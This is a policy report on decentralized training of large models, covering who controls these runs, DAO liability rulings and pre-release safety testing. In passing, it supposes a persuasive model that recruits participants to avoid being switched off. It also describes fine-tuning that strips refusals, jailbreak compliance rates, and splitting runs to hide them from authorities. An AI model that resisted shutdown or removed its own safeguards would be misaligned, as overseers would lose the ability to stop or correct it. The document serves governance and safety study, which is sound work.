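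### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, gets around this by letting the sites work alone most of the time:

1. Every site starts from the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for many steps without talking to the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference sums up what it learned.
4. The sites average these differences, update the shared weights and begin again.

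INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained in late 2024, shows how much this saves. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, its gradient takes up 320 gigabits. Averaging moves roughly twice that over each site's link, or 640 gigabits. At 500 megabits per second, the low end of the speeds in that run, one exchange takes

(640 × 10^9) ÷ (500 × 10^6) = 1,280 seconds

or about 21 minutes. A training step took only about 23 seconds, so 100 steps would have meant 38 minutes of computing and about 36 hours of waiting.

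Prime Intellect's team exchanged updates once every 100 steps and rounded each value to 8 bits, which cut the traffic by a factor of 100 × 4 = 400. On the same link, each exchange would take about 5 minutes. In the actual run, the median exchange took 103 seconds between American sites and 469 seconds across three continents. Even in the global setup, the machines spent 83% of their time computing.

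The method reduces model quality somewhat because the copies drift apart while the sites train separately. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and that a run with 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a centralized one to match its performance. At a legal threshold set in FLOP, a decentralized model would therefore tend to be weaker than a conventional one.

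Covenant-72B used a successor called SparseLoCo, which compresses updates much more. Each participant trains for 30 steps and then sends only the 64 largest values from each block of 4,096. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, a factor of about 146. An upload for the whole model falls from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Each participant saves what it leaves out and adds most of it to its next update.

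In both methods, every participant needs enough hardware for the whole model. The startup Pluralis instead splits the model up, so each participant holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results along. An earlier public run of this kind trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. In *Agora*, which describes Pluralis's latest system, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that the uncompressed results for one sequence of text would take several seconds to send over a home connection. They redesigned the layers to shrink the results to about a hundredth of their size.

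### How a network admits strangers, checks their work and pays them

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants supply computing for AI tasks. Lidin and colleagues describe a cycle that repeated roughly every 21 minutes:

1. A participant who has registered on the blockchain trains the current model on an assigned portion of the text.
2. The participant uploads the compressed update to online storage that the others can read.
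3. A validator, running scoring software called Gauntlet, applies some of the updates to the model and measures how much better it predicts a small sample of text.
4. The validator compares the gain on the assigned text with the gain on other text. If the other text improved more, the participant probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score.
5. The validator picks up to 20 updates. Everyone downloads them, scales down any that are unusually large, and applies them, so all the copies match again.

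Gauntlet also governs the rewards. On average 24 participants submitted an update in each round and the validator accepted 17.

These checks catch people who do no work or try to wreck the run. They measure only how well the model predicts text, so an update that also taught the model something dangerous would pass as long as prediction improved. Proving that a participant did the assigned calculation is harder. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, found no effective way to do it for large models, partly because rounding makes the same calculation give slightly different results each time. He suggests instead that participants put down a deposit, which they lose if the network rechecks a sample of their work and finds cheating.

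Pluralis screens participants before they join. In its 2026 run, a server called the Authorizer could check a newcomer's computer memory, connection speed and identity, and whether the newcomer was running unaltered software. It issued a short-lived signed credential to those it admitted. Other machines would connect only to participants with a valid credential, so Pluralis could expel someone by not renewing theirs.

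### The main runs

The table lists the runs that trained a model from scratch. The compute figures are estimates from the usual rule of thumb, except for the one Pluralis measured itself.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Open to strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | October–November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 compute providers | No |
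| Psyche Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | No |
| Covenant-72B | Announced March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 over the run | Yes, with about eight data-centre chips |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 contributed machines | Yes, after screening |

Nous Research develops Consilience and coordinates its training through its Psyche network. The details here come from Lidin and colleagues, who ran a competing project. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, they found that a version from Consilience's first training run scored 24%, about what guessing would give with four options. Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) called Covenant-72B a standard model by the norms of 2023 or 2024 and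 a little old-fashioned for 2026. It was interesting because of how it was trained.

Anyone could register to take part in training Covenant-72B, but few people could afford the hardware. *Orion-100B*, a paper from the rival developer Macrocosmos, estimates that the hardware for one participant costs about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and concludes that "almost no one can join". Pluralis-8B was more open in practice. Most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days.

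Macrocosmos says its design needs only one older data-centre chip per participant. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls the resulting 100-billion-parameter run the largest decentralized one ever announced. It is the largest by parameter count, but probably not by compute. The run used 48 A100 chips, which peak at about 312 trillion operations a second each, so they would need about a year at full speed to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B. In another Macrocosmos run, 128 strangers' machines joined within minutes, according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*. This shows that the network can recruit quickly, but not that it can train a strong model.

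Strangers have also helped to train existing models further. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model across an open network. Contributors only generated the model's attempts at tasks. This suits slow connections because contributors can use a version of the model that is a few training steps old.

### The distance to the largest runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI found a thousandfold gap between decentralized runs and the frontier. At the growth rates it measured, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years, but it doubts growth will last that long. It looked at Folding@home and at Bitcoin, whose machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, and concluded that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. That would sustain the current growth for three to six years.

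Decentralized training runs appear to have grown more slowly in 2026. A 20-fold increase on the largest run in Epoch AI's data would have produced one of about 10^25 FLOP by now, but the largest with published figures is still Covenant-72B, at a twentieth of that. If the biggest company runs have meanwhile reached 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the gap has widened to about 6,000-fold.

Covenant-72B's settings also show what it would take to cross the EU threshold. Each round covered about 200 million tokens:

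17 participants × 30 steps × 192 sequences × 2,048 tokens ≈ 2 × 10^8

That is about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP every 21 minutes. At this pace the network would need four to five years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Finishing in four months would take about 14 times as many machines, plus more to offset the quality lost by adding sites. A well-funded network could probably buy or attract that much hardware. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was already planning a far larger model.

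Authorities might also have trouble noticing such a run. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication methods make it easier for one developer to split a run across several cloud providers and hide its size. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged data only about every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid attention could lengthen the interval or disguise the traffic.

### Who held control in each run

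Kryś and colleagues point out that a network of scattered computers can still be centralized if a single server combines the updates or an organisation tells the machines what to do. For pre-release testing, it helps to distinguish more kinds of control than these two.

| Control point | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
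| Picking the data | Prime Intellect's team | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Setting the rules | Prime Intellect's team | Covenant AI, with open registration | Pluralis |
| Holding the keys to entry | Approved providers on a private network | Registration on the Bittensor blockchain | Pluralis, through signed credentials |
| Validating updates | No scoring reported | A validator running Gauntlet | Pluralis machines did all the averaging |
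| Publishing or saving the official weights | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Full copies during training | Every provider's site | Every participant | Pluralis |

Prime Intellect could easily have added a testing step before releasing INTELLECT-1. After 42 days of pretraining, its team and partners ran 16 rounds of fine-tuning, 8 rounds of training on preferences between answers, and 16 merges of candidate models. Evaluators could have tested the model during this work. The risk was a leak from the compute providers, whose sites each held a full copy of the model. Prime Intellect had approved the providers, but its acknowledgements identify several only by online handles, which would make it hard to enforce a promise not to leak the model.

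Consilience's weights appeared under the Psyche Foundation's name. The organisers could probably have tested the model before publishing it, with the same risk of a leak as for INTELLECT-1.

Covenant AI closely managed the training of Covenant-72B. When fewer participants joined than expected, it changed the training schedule, and when progress stalled, it reduced the size of each shared update. It benchmarked the model partway through training, as Templar Research's *checkpoint one* reports, and fine-tuned the final model offline. It could have run safety tests at any of these points.

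But strangers would already have had the weights by the time of those tests. Anyone with the right hardware could have registered, kept a copy of the model after any round and left. To test in time, Covenant AI would have had to evaluate versions throughout the run and stop before the model became dangerous. Covenant AI might not have had full control over stopping, either. BlockEden.xyz says the network survived a governance crisis and describes it as a bet that its system of rewards matters more than the people who built it.

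The Pluralis-8B run was open to strangers, but Pluralis kept full control of it. Contributors could work only on the middle five of the model's seven stages, while Pluralis kept machines in all seven and saved the checkpoints. Pluralis had every piece of the model and could have put them together, although the abstract of *Agora* states that no single party ever had the full weights. Avraham and colleagues concede elsewhere that the run "was not decentralized". Pluralis could have tested the model before giving anyone else a copy, and could have ended training by switching off its machines. Its public dashboard showed benchmark scores during training, so regular testing in such a run is possible.

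Participants who never receive the full model can't leak it, so the network doesn't have to trust them. But this gives the organiser all the power a company would have. Who would be legally responsible for a network without such an organiser is a separate question.

### Models whose weights nobody holds in full

Pluralis wants no one, including itself, to have the full weights. Long, who works there, proposes "protocol models", which many parties train and run together, each holding only a piece. Contributors earn credentials in proportion to the computing they supply. They need these credentials to use the model, and can sell that access to others. Keeping the weights split protects the credentials' value, because if anyone could download the weights, someone would offer the model more cheaply from an ordinary data centre.

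Even when a model is split among participants, one of them could copy it by repeatedly leaving and rejoining to collect different pieces. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a defence in which the network keeps transforming the pieces in ways that cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same but pieces collected at different times don't fit together. In tests on language models with around a billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left performance intact with little overhead. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and the method would also have to withstand participants who combine pieces they hold at the same time.

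Other designs split the training but still let one party see the whole model. In a small experiment reported in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), six workers on one machine trained separate blocks of a model. A coordinator then assembled the blocks and evaluated the whole model, so it could also have run safety tests.

A truly unextractable model wouldn't be open-weight, and testing it would be different. The network could stay closed to the public until evaluators had finished, and it could add safeguards later because nobody would have a copy without them. Evaluators could send the model questions as usual, but they couldn't run a worst-case fine-tuning test on their own computers, so the network would have to let them fine-tune a version inside it. Credential holders, who start earning only when the model opens for use, would decide whether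 to wait for the results.

### The "no off switch" debate

Long argues that decentralization lowers the overall risk from advanced AI, for several reasons:

- Smaller companies and countries could own part of a powerful model, so less power would sit with a few firms.
- Developers would have less reason to race, since pooling computers would get them further than competing.
- The training data and methods would be public, which makes hidden flaws or deliberate sabotage easier to find.
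- With unextractable weights, nobody could strip out safeguards alone, because changes would need the community's agreement.

He also names a serious new danger, the "No-Off Problem". A company can cut the power to its servers, but a decentralized model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online, and they have a reason to stay if it earns them money. A persuasive model might also recruit more participants. Long suggests that outsiders could derail a dangerous training run by joining it and paying to submit bad updates, but he points out that this works only while the network is poor at spotting them. If the network checked updates perfectly, it would be almost impossible to stop this way, and outsiders might have to cut the communication lines instead.

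Kryś and colleagues compare decentralized models to ordinary open-weight models, which nobody can recall either. Running a large open-weight model for many users, however, takes specialised chips, usually in data centres that authorities can find. A network that spreads this work across many small machines could remove that last point of control, and they know of no clear solution. They also see benefits, such as training on private data that owners won't hand over, and don't judge whether decentralization is good or bad on balance. They recommend measuring how much risk it adds to what already exists.

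Long's argument about racing is the weakest, because Macrocosmos and Covenant AI, which run on the same blockchain, already compete over whose model is largest and cheapest to train. His argument about openness is better, since Covenant AI did publish its data sources and settings, but finding out whether a model can help build a weapon takes testing, not just knowledge of its training data. His point about safeguards depends on unextractable weights, which no frontier-scale model has yet.

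The shutdown problem has not yet arisen either. Pluralis could have ended its run at will, and Covenant-72B is an ordinary open-weight model that anyone can run on their own hardware. But methods for serving a model over the internet are improving. Toth and Oprisa spread a test load the size of a 76-billion-parameter model over three machines. A network that could train a frontier-scale model, hide its weights and serve it without an organiser would need testing before it opened, because nobody could be sure of switching it off afterwards.

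## Legal responsibility for a model that no organisation owns

American courts have had to decide whom to hold responsible when an online group with no legal form breaks the law. The groups were decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern a piece of software, usually a financial service, by voting with crypto tokens. In two of the three main cases, the judge focused on the people running the software rather than the software itself. In the third, an appeals court found that one of the government's powers did not extend to software nobody could control. None of the cases involved AI, but they give the best indication of what would happen if strangers trained a frontier-scale model together and nobody admitted to being in charge.

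### Ooki DAO: a group that didn't turn up in court

The company bZeroX ran a trading platform on which anyone with a crypto wallet could bet on the prices of digital currencies with borrowed money. bZeroX held "administrator keys", which let it change the code, pause trading and direct users' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to the holders of its token, a group later renamed Ooki DAO. The platform kept operating as before and collecting fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the platform out of regulators' reach.

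The CFTC sued the DAO itself, and nobody appeared in court to defend it. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the law applied to the DAO. The statute covers any "person", including associations, and he found that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California and federal law. He had jurisdiction because token holders had voted, and the founders had promoted the platform, from inside the United States. Crypto companies and advocacy groups argued that the holders didn't really operate the platform, but Orrick answered that they controlled the keys.

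Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also bans the DAO from trading and extends to any company that hosts its website or registers its domain name. He reasoned that removing the site might be the only way to give his injunction any effect.

Because the DAO didn't appear, Orrick took the CFTC's allegations as true, and no higher court tested his reasoning. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that a default judgment has little force as precedent. It also quotes a lawyer who attributed the DAO's absence to the risk of personal liability, since anyone who came forward to defend it would have identified themselves as a member.

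Users of the same platform brought a separate suit, *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. According to Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023), the judge accepted at an early stage that the token holders could be partners in a business and owe its users a duty of care. In theory, a creditor could then pursue the personal assets of any holder, even one who took little or no part in decisions.

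### Lido DAO: which members are responsible?

Lido DAO pools people's ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, puts it up as collateral for the computers that validate transactions, and keeps a share of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities.

A company called Dolphin, appearing for Lido DAO, argued that Lido was autonomous software and couldn't be sued. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) recounts how Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument in November 2024. He wrote that the alleged actions were "the actions of an entity run by people". Lido had a treasury, took votes and had hired more than 70 employees. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to,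 and each partner is liable for all its debts.

Chhabria let the case proceed against three of the four firms. According to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, two had helped to guide Lido's governance or presented themselves as taking part in it. The third, a closer call, had bought many tokens, voted, and said it intended to be active. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged only that it had bought tokens. He did not decide whether the partners were only the founders or everyone who had ever voted or held a token. Goldman (2024), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, doubts that token holders can be clearly divided into partners and non-partners, since every token carries a vote.

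The ruling decided only that Samuels had alleged enough for the case to proceed. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court found that any right to arbitrate had lapsed after months of litigation. That order didn't settle who the partners were.

How Dolphin came to represent Lido also matters for testing rules. On 27 June 2024 the court deemed the DAO served with the lawsuit, and Samuels's side posted a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint* (2024) on the DAO's forum. The DAO had 14 days to respond. Under the forum proposal *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO* (2024), token holders skipped their usual timetable and voted to hire Dolphin, with a budget of up to 200,000 DAI, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Voting closed on 9 July, two days before the deadline.

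The EU gives a provider the same two weeks to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, so a network with a treasury and a working voting system could appoint someone in time. But Dolphin had authority only to ask the court to dismiss the case. It couldn't accept legal papers for the DAO or represent it generally, and a model's provider would need someone with much broader authority.

### Tornado Cash: software that nobody can control

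Tornado Cash mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. The US Treasury imposed sanctions that barred Americans from using it, alleging that it helped criminals, including North Korean hackers, launder money. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) reports that six users sued and lost in the district court.

The plaintiffs challenging the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block "property". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the mixer's core programs weren't property, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The developers had permanently given up the ability to change them.

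BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their software, and that the court's reasoning probably wouldn't protect them. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that prosecutors can still pursue the people involved despite the ruling. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, but that August a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

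Published model weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs because nobody can stop a stranger from running a copy. Until the release, a decentralized training run is much more like Ooki's platform, which people controlled with keys. Someone has to choose the data, fix the code and adjust the settings when progress stalls, as Covenant AI did several times.

The Tornado Cash ruling also depended on the word "property", which doesn't appear in the definitions of "provider" and "frontier developer", so the claim that nobody owns a model is a weak defence.

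Orrick's reasoning would apply most easily in New York, whose definition of "person" includes associations and groups acting in concert. California's AI law doesn't define "person", but the state's Corporations Code treats any group joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose as an unincorporated association, whether or not it seeks profit. That definition would cover both BigScience and a token network. Under the same code, membership alone doesn't make someone liable for a nonprofit association's debts, but partners in a business are liable for its debts. Volunteers therefore risk less than people who train a model in return for a share of its earnings.

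### Who could have tested the model?

The DAO cases show that a court can hold somebody responsible after the fact, but pre-release testing needs somebody who can act before the model is released. Suppose a company starts a training run like Covenant-72B, in which strangers register to contribute computers, but the run exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Six parties might bear the duty to test the model.

| Candidate | Knew the scale? | Could have tested? | Could have stopped the release? | Within a court's reach? |
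|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating company | Yes | Yes | The official release, but not a leak | Usually |
| Token holders | If they followed the run | Large investors could pay for it | Only if tokens carry votes over the run | Investment firms yes, anonymous holders rarely |
| Validators | Yes | Yes | Only by acting together | Often known only by a blockchain address |
| People lending computers | Roughly | Those with a full copy and hardware to spare | No | Some of them |
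| Uploader of the final weights | Probably | Yes | Only until someone else uploads a copy | If the account shows a real identity |
| Hosting site | Once the files arrive | In principle | Only on its own site | Yes |

The company that initiates a training run is the obvious party to hold responsible. It wrote the rules, it can total up the compute, and in every run so far it could have tested the model itself. Its best argument would be that it only published software which others chose to run. A similar argument worked in a 2025 case that Donoho describes, *Risley v. Universal Navigation*. The federal appeals court in New York found no plausible claim that the developers of a decentralized exchange, who had only written automated code, were the legal sellers of the tokens traded on it. But that case was about who sold the tokens under securities law, whereas the California and New York rules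 apply to whoever trained a model or "initiated" its training. A company that launches a run has initiated training even if strangers do all the computing.

Making token holders responsible would put pressure on the people with money. After Lido, a fund that votes on a network's affairs has reason to ask whether anyone has budgeted for safety tests, because a claimant could pursue the fund for the network's whole liability. The same risk might drive investors away. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that they avoid DAOs or back only those registered as limited liability companies, for example in Wyoming or Utah. Backing only registered DAOs would be good for testing, since a registered company can hire evaluators and sign contracts. Small holders are poor candidates for responsibility because most have never seen the weights, and a token may give them no say over a particular run.

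Validators already have the current model and score it every round, so they could add tests for dangerous abilities at regular points in training. They could also stop the run by refusing every update. But if the rules let new validators join, one that stopped work over a bad result would lose its rewards and another would take its place. Validators would therefore have to adopt the tests as a shared rule.

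Putting the duty on each person lending computers makes little sense. If 70 participants split 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP evenly, each would supply about 2 × 10^24, or 2% of the American threshold. As with institutions that split a joint run, New York's law might still count them together, while California's, read literally, would count none of them.

The uploader is the last person who can insist on a test before the public gets the model. A participant who uploaded the weights under their own name would also have helped develop the model, so the EU might treat them as its provider. But everyone with a full copy can upload it. If the duty fell on the first uploader, careful participants would hold back and someone would publish the model from a throwaway account.

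Hosting sites are the easiest to find, and the Ooki order shows that a court can direct them to take something down. But they have no duty to test models that others upload, and taking down a model page, unlike taking down Ooki's website, leaves every downloaded copy working.

### When the initiator leaves and training continues

Giving up control of their platform did little to protect the founders of bZeroX. Orrick's order notes that they had already settled with the CFTC and admitted to running the platform unlawfully. He also cited the transfer, apparently made to avoid regulation, as a reason for a permanent injunction. According to Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*, the *Sarcuni* judge warned that courts will treat people who attempt such evasion as a general partnership.

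A company that leaves a training run may escape more responsibility because of how the AI laws define their terms. Suppose it launches a run planned at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and leaves halfway through. It has "initiated" training with the intention of passing the threshold, so it is a frontier developer in both New York and California. But most of a frontier developer's duties arise when it deploys the model, and here the network will deploy it instead. New York can treat the remaining participants as a group that trained the model, but California would have to persuade a court that the network itself is a person.

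If the company had planned a smaller run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the participants had kept training the same weights past 10^26, the company might have no obligations in either state, because it would neither have used that much compute nor intended to.

The EU's rule for joint projects points to the coordinator. Once the company has left, that could be the people who maintain the code or the token holders who approve changes to it. The Commission could treat them together as an "other body". Kryś and colleagues describe a true peer-to-peer network in which machines check one another's work, reorganise when one drops out and pass instructions to new machines. They say such a network might leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". If a training run reached that stage, the law would still have terms for the group, but a demand for test results might reach nobody with the money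 or authority to produce them.

The initiator therefore needs to arrange testing before it leaves. It could set aside part of the network's funds for evaluators and program the software to pause training at a set amount of compute until a named evaluator approves the next stage. Where participants hold full copies of the model, as in Covenant-72B, they could remove the pause and continue training. The design Pluralis used in 2026 is more promising, because outsiders held only some of the model's pieces. A company leaving such a run would have to hand over the remaining pieces, and it could refuse until the tests were finished.

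### A lighter status: the EU's open-source steward

Most of these problems would be smaller if collectives registered a legal entity, but registering also gives regulators somebody to fine. The EU faced a similar problem with free software. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes manufacturers responsible for the security of digital products, and nonprofit foundations that look after widely used free programs feared that it would treat them as manufacturers. Legislators created a separate role for them, the "open-source software steward", defined as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable.

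Under Article 24 of that Act, a steward must

- adopt and document a policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the authorities when they ask, and give them that documentation;
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in developing the product, and severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for that development.

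Authorities can order a steward to correct its failings but can't fine it. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and stewards' duties apply from 11 December 2027.

The AI Act has no category for a "model steward" that could face orders but no fines, and no legislature appears to have proposed one. The Act's fines apply even to a provider with no revenue, so members of a collective have a good reason not to register. A steward category could remove that reason. It would suit Project Tapestry, where the AI Alliance might run the merging and publish the shared model without selling it. It might also suit a successor to Apertus trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

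The steward's role in software would need changes to suit models, because most of a steward's work comes after release. When someone finds a security flaw in a free program, the steward helps to get it fixed and users install the new version. That doesn't work for downloaded weights, so a model steward would mainly have to test the model before release and control the weights until the tests were done. The Cyber Resilience Act can also place light duties on stewards because a manufacturer that builds free software into a product must check it first. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model could run checks too, but by then anyone who wanted the model for an attack would have it.

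Companies would also want steward status. If stewards were exempt from fines, a commercial developer could set up a foundation to publish its models, much as bZeroX handed its platform to a DAO. The Cyber Resilience Act guards against this by excluding manufacturers from the role. An AI version of the rule could likewise exclude any body that a commercial developer controls, or whose backers sell access to the model.

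A steward category would also not help a network that refuses to form a legal entity, since a steward must be a legal person. BigScience would have had to register before it could use the status. For token networks, Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* treats a "legal wrapper", a registered company or foundation that acts for the DAO, as a remedy for members' liability. A wrapper limits what members can lose but does not itself create safety duties. Legislators could link this protection to safety duties by offering steward status only to a wrapper that controls the official weights and has money set aside for testing.

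## What testing an open model involves and how an unfunded project could get it done

Testing an open-weight model before release takes four steps. Evaluators measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, check how well its safeguards hold, alter the model as a hostile user would and measure again, and then decide whether to publish it. OpenAI paid for most of this when it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. A university consortium with a supercomputer can do a good part of it, as with the second version of Apertus. A volunteer collective can manage the cheap parts but needs outside help with the rest.

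### From capability tests to the release decision

**Capability tests** cover biology, hacking and autonomy. Biology tests mostly use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. The best-known public one is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In harder tests, the model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure or supply the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. Hacking tests include capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Autonomy tests measure how far the model gets without help on long tasks, such as running its own AI experiments.

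**Safeguard tests** measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. EPFL and its partners ran one such test, HarmBench, on Apertus 1.5, which they released in October 2026. The 8-billion-parameter version complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when the requests used human-written jailbreaks. Evaluators also need to check whether a model refuses harmless requests. Safety training raised the same version's refusal rate from 3.6% to 81.5% on a set of requests that looked suspicious but were mostly harmless.

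These results apply to the model that ordinary users will encounter. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so evaluators also run a **worst-case fine-tuning test**, in which they retrain it themselves and repeat the capability tests.

**The release decision** comes last. Someone with the authority to stop the release has to compare the results with a standard set in advance.

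### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of its larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, is the fullest public example of worst-case testing. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't have trained such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker:

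1. They put the model through extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and private biology data, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles with a terminal and a browser, and blocked websites that carried the solutions.
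4. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

Under its internal rules, OpenAI rates a model's biological ability "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had judged o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one biology test, did worse on the others, and fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found the altered model about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

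The hacking results were weaker. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and no model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. On professional-level puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the release decision depended on whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests.

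That comparison is weak because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they don't know how dangerous an attacker could make them. They also warn against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. Their training data was also small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

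They left out tests of self-improvement, OpenAI's category for autonomy in AI research, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level. A project releasing a model today would have to check that assumption. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). In mid-2025, o3 couldn't get through much simpler networks.

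Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the model's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. A project with little money could do both for far less than a million dollars, and would probably learn most of what OpenAI learned about biology. The specialised hacking training added little, which they attribute to the model's lack of general skills, such as managing its time and using tools properly.

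### What remains unsolved

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Four concern this kind of testing, and the most basic of these is the lack of an agreed standard procedure. The only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release was gpt-oss.

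Besides fine-tuning a model, users can delete some of its weights, store them at lower precision, merge it with another model or change its internal calculations as it runs. Each of these can weaken safeguards, and a model that resists one may fail against another. Even a plain fine-tuning attack depends on choices such as the data, the number of steps and how much each step changes the weights, and testing every combination would cost too much. A worst-case test therefore gives a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. In OpenAI's test, one well-equipped team failed to make gpt-oss highly dangerous, but a better method might succeed.

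Casper and colleagues also doubt that developers can build in enough resistance to matter. Outside testers have generally needed no more than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to undo the protections that developers add after the main training.

### What open projects have tested

Noncommercial projects have a much thinner testing record than OpenAI, but it has improved. BigScience released BLOOM in 2022, two years before WMDP existed. The BLOOM paper reports tests of language skills and a check for social bias, but no tests for help with weapons or hacking.

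Ai2 released every stage, checkpoint and piece of training data behind its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Outsiders can therefore run any test on them, but only after release. Prime Intellect's release post for INTELLECT-3 covers benchmarks and training methods but mentions no safety tests, and the contents list of its technical report (Senghaas and colleagues) has no section on safety.

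The Apertus 1.5 team did the most testing. They checked by hand whether each release candidate would help with weapons, hacking, influence operations, child sexual abuse or other harms, and a single severe and likely risk could block the release. They also gave outside evaluators access to "abliterated" copies, edited to remove the model's tendency to refuse. The team thinks Apertus is protected from misuse mainly by its limited ability, and much less by its refusals.

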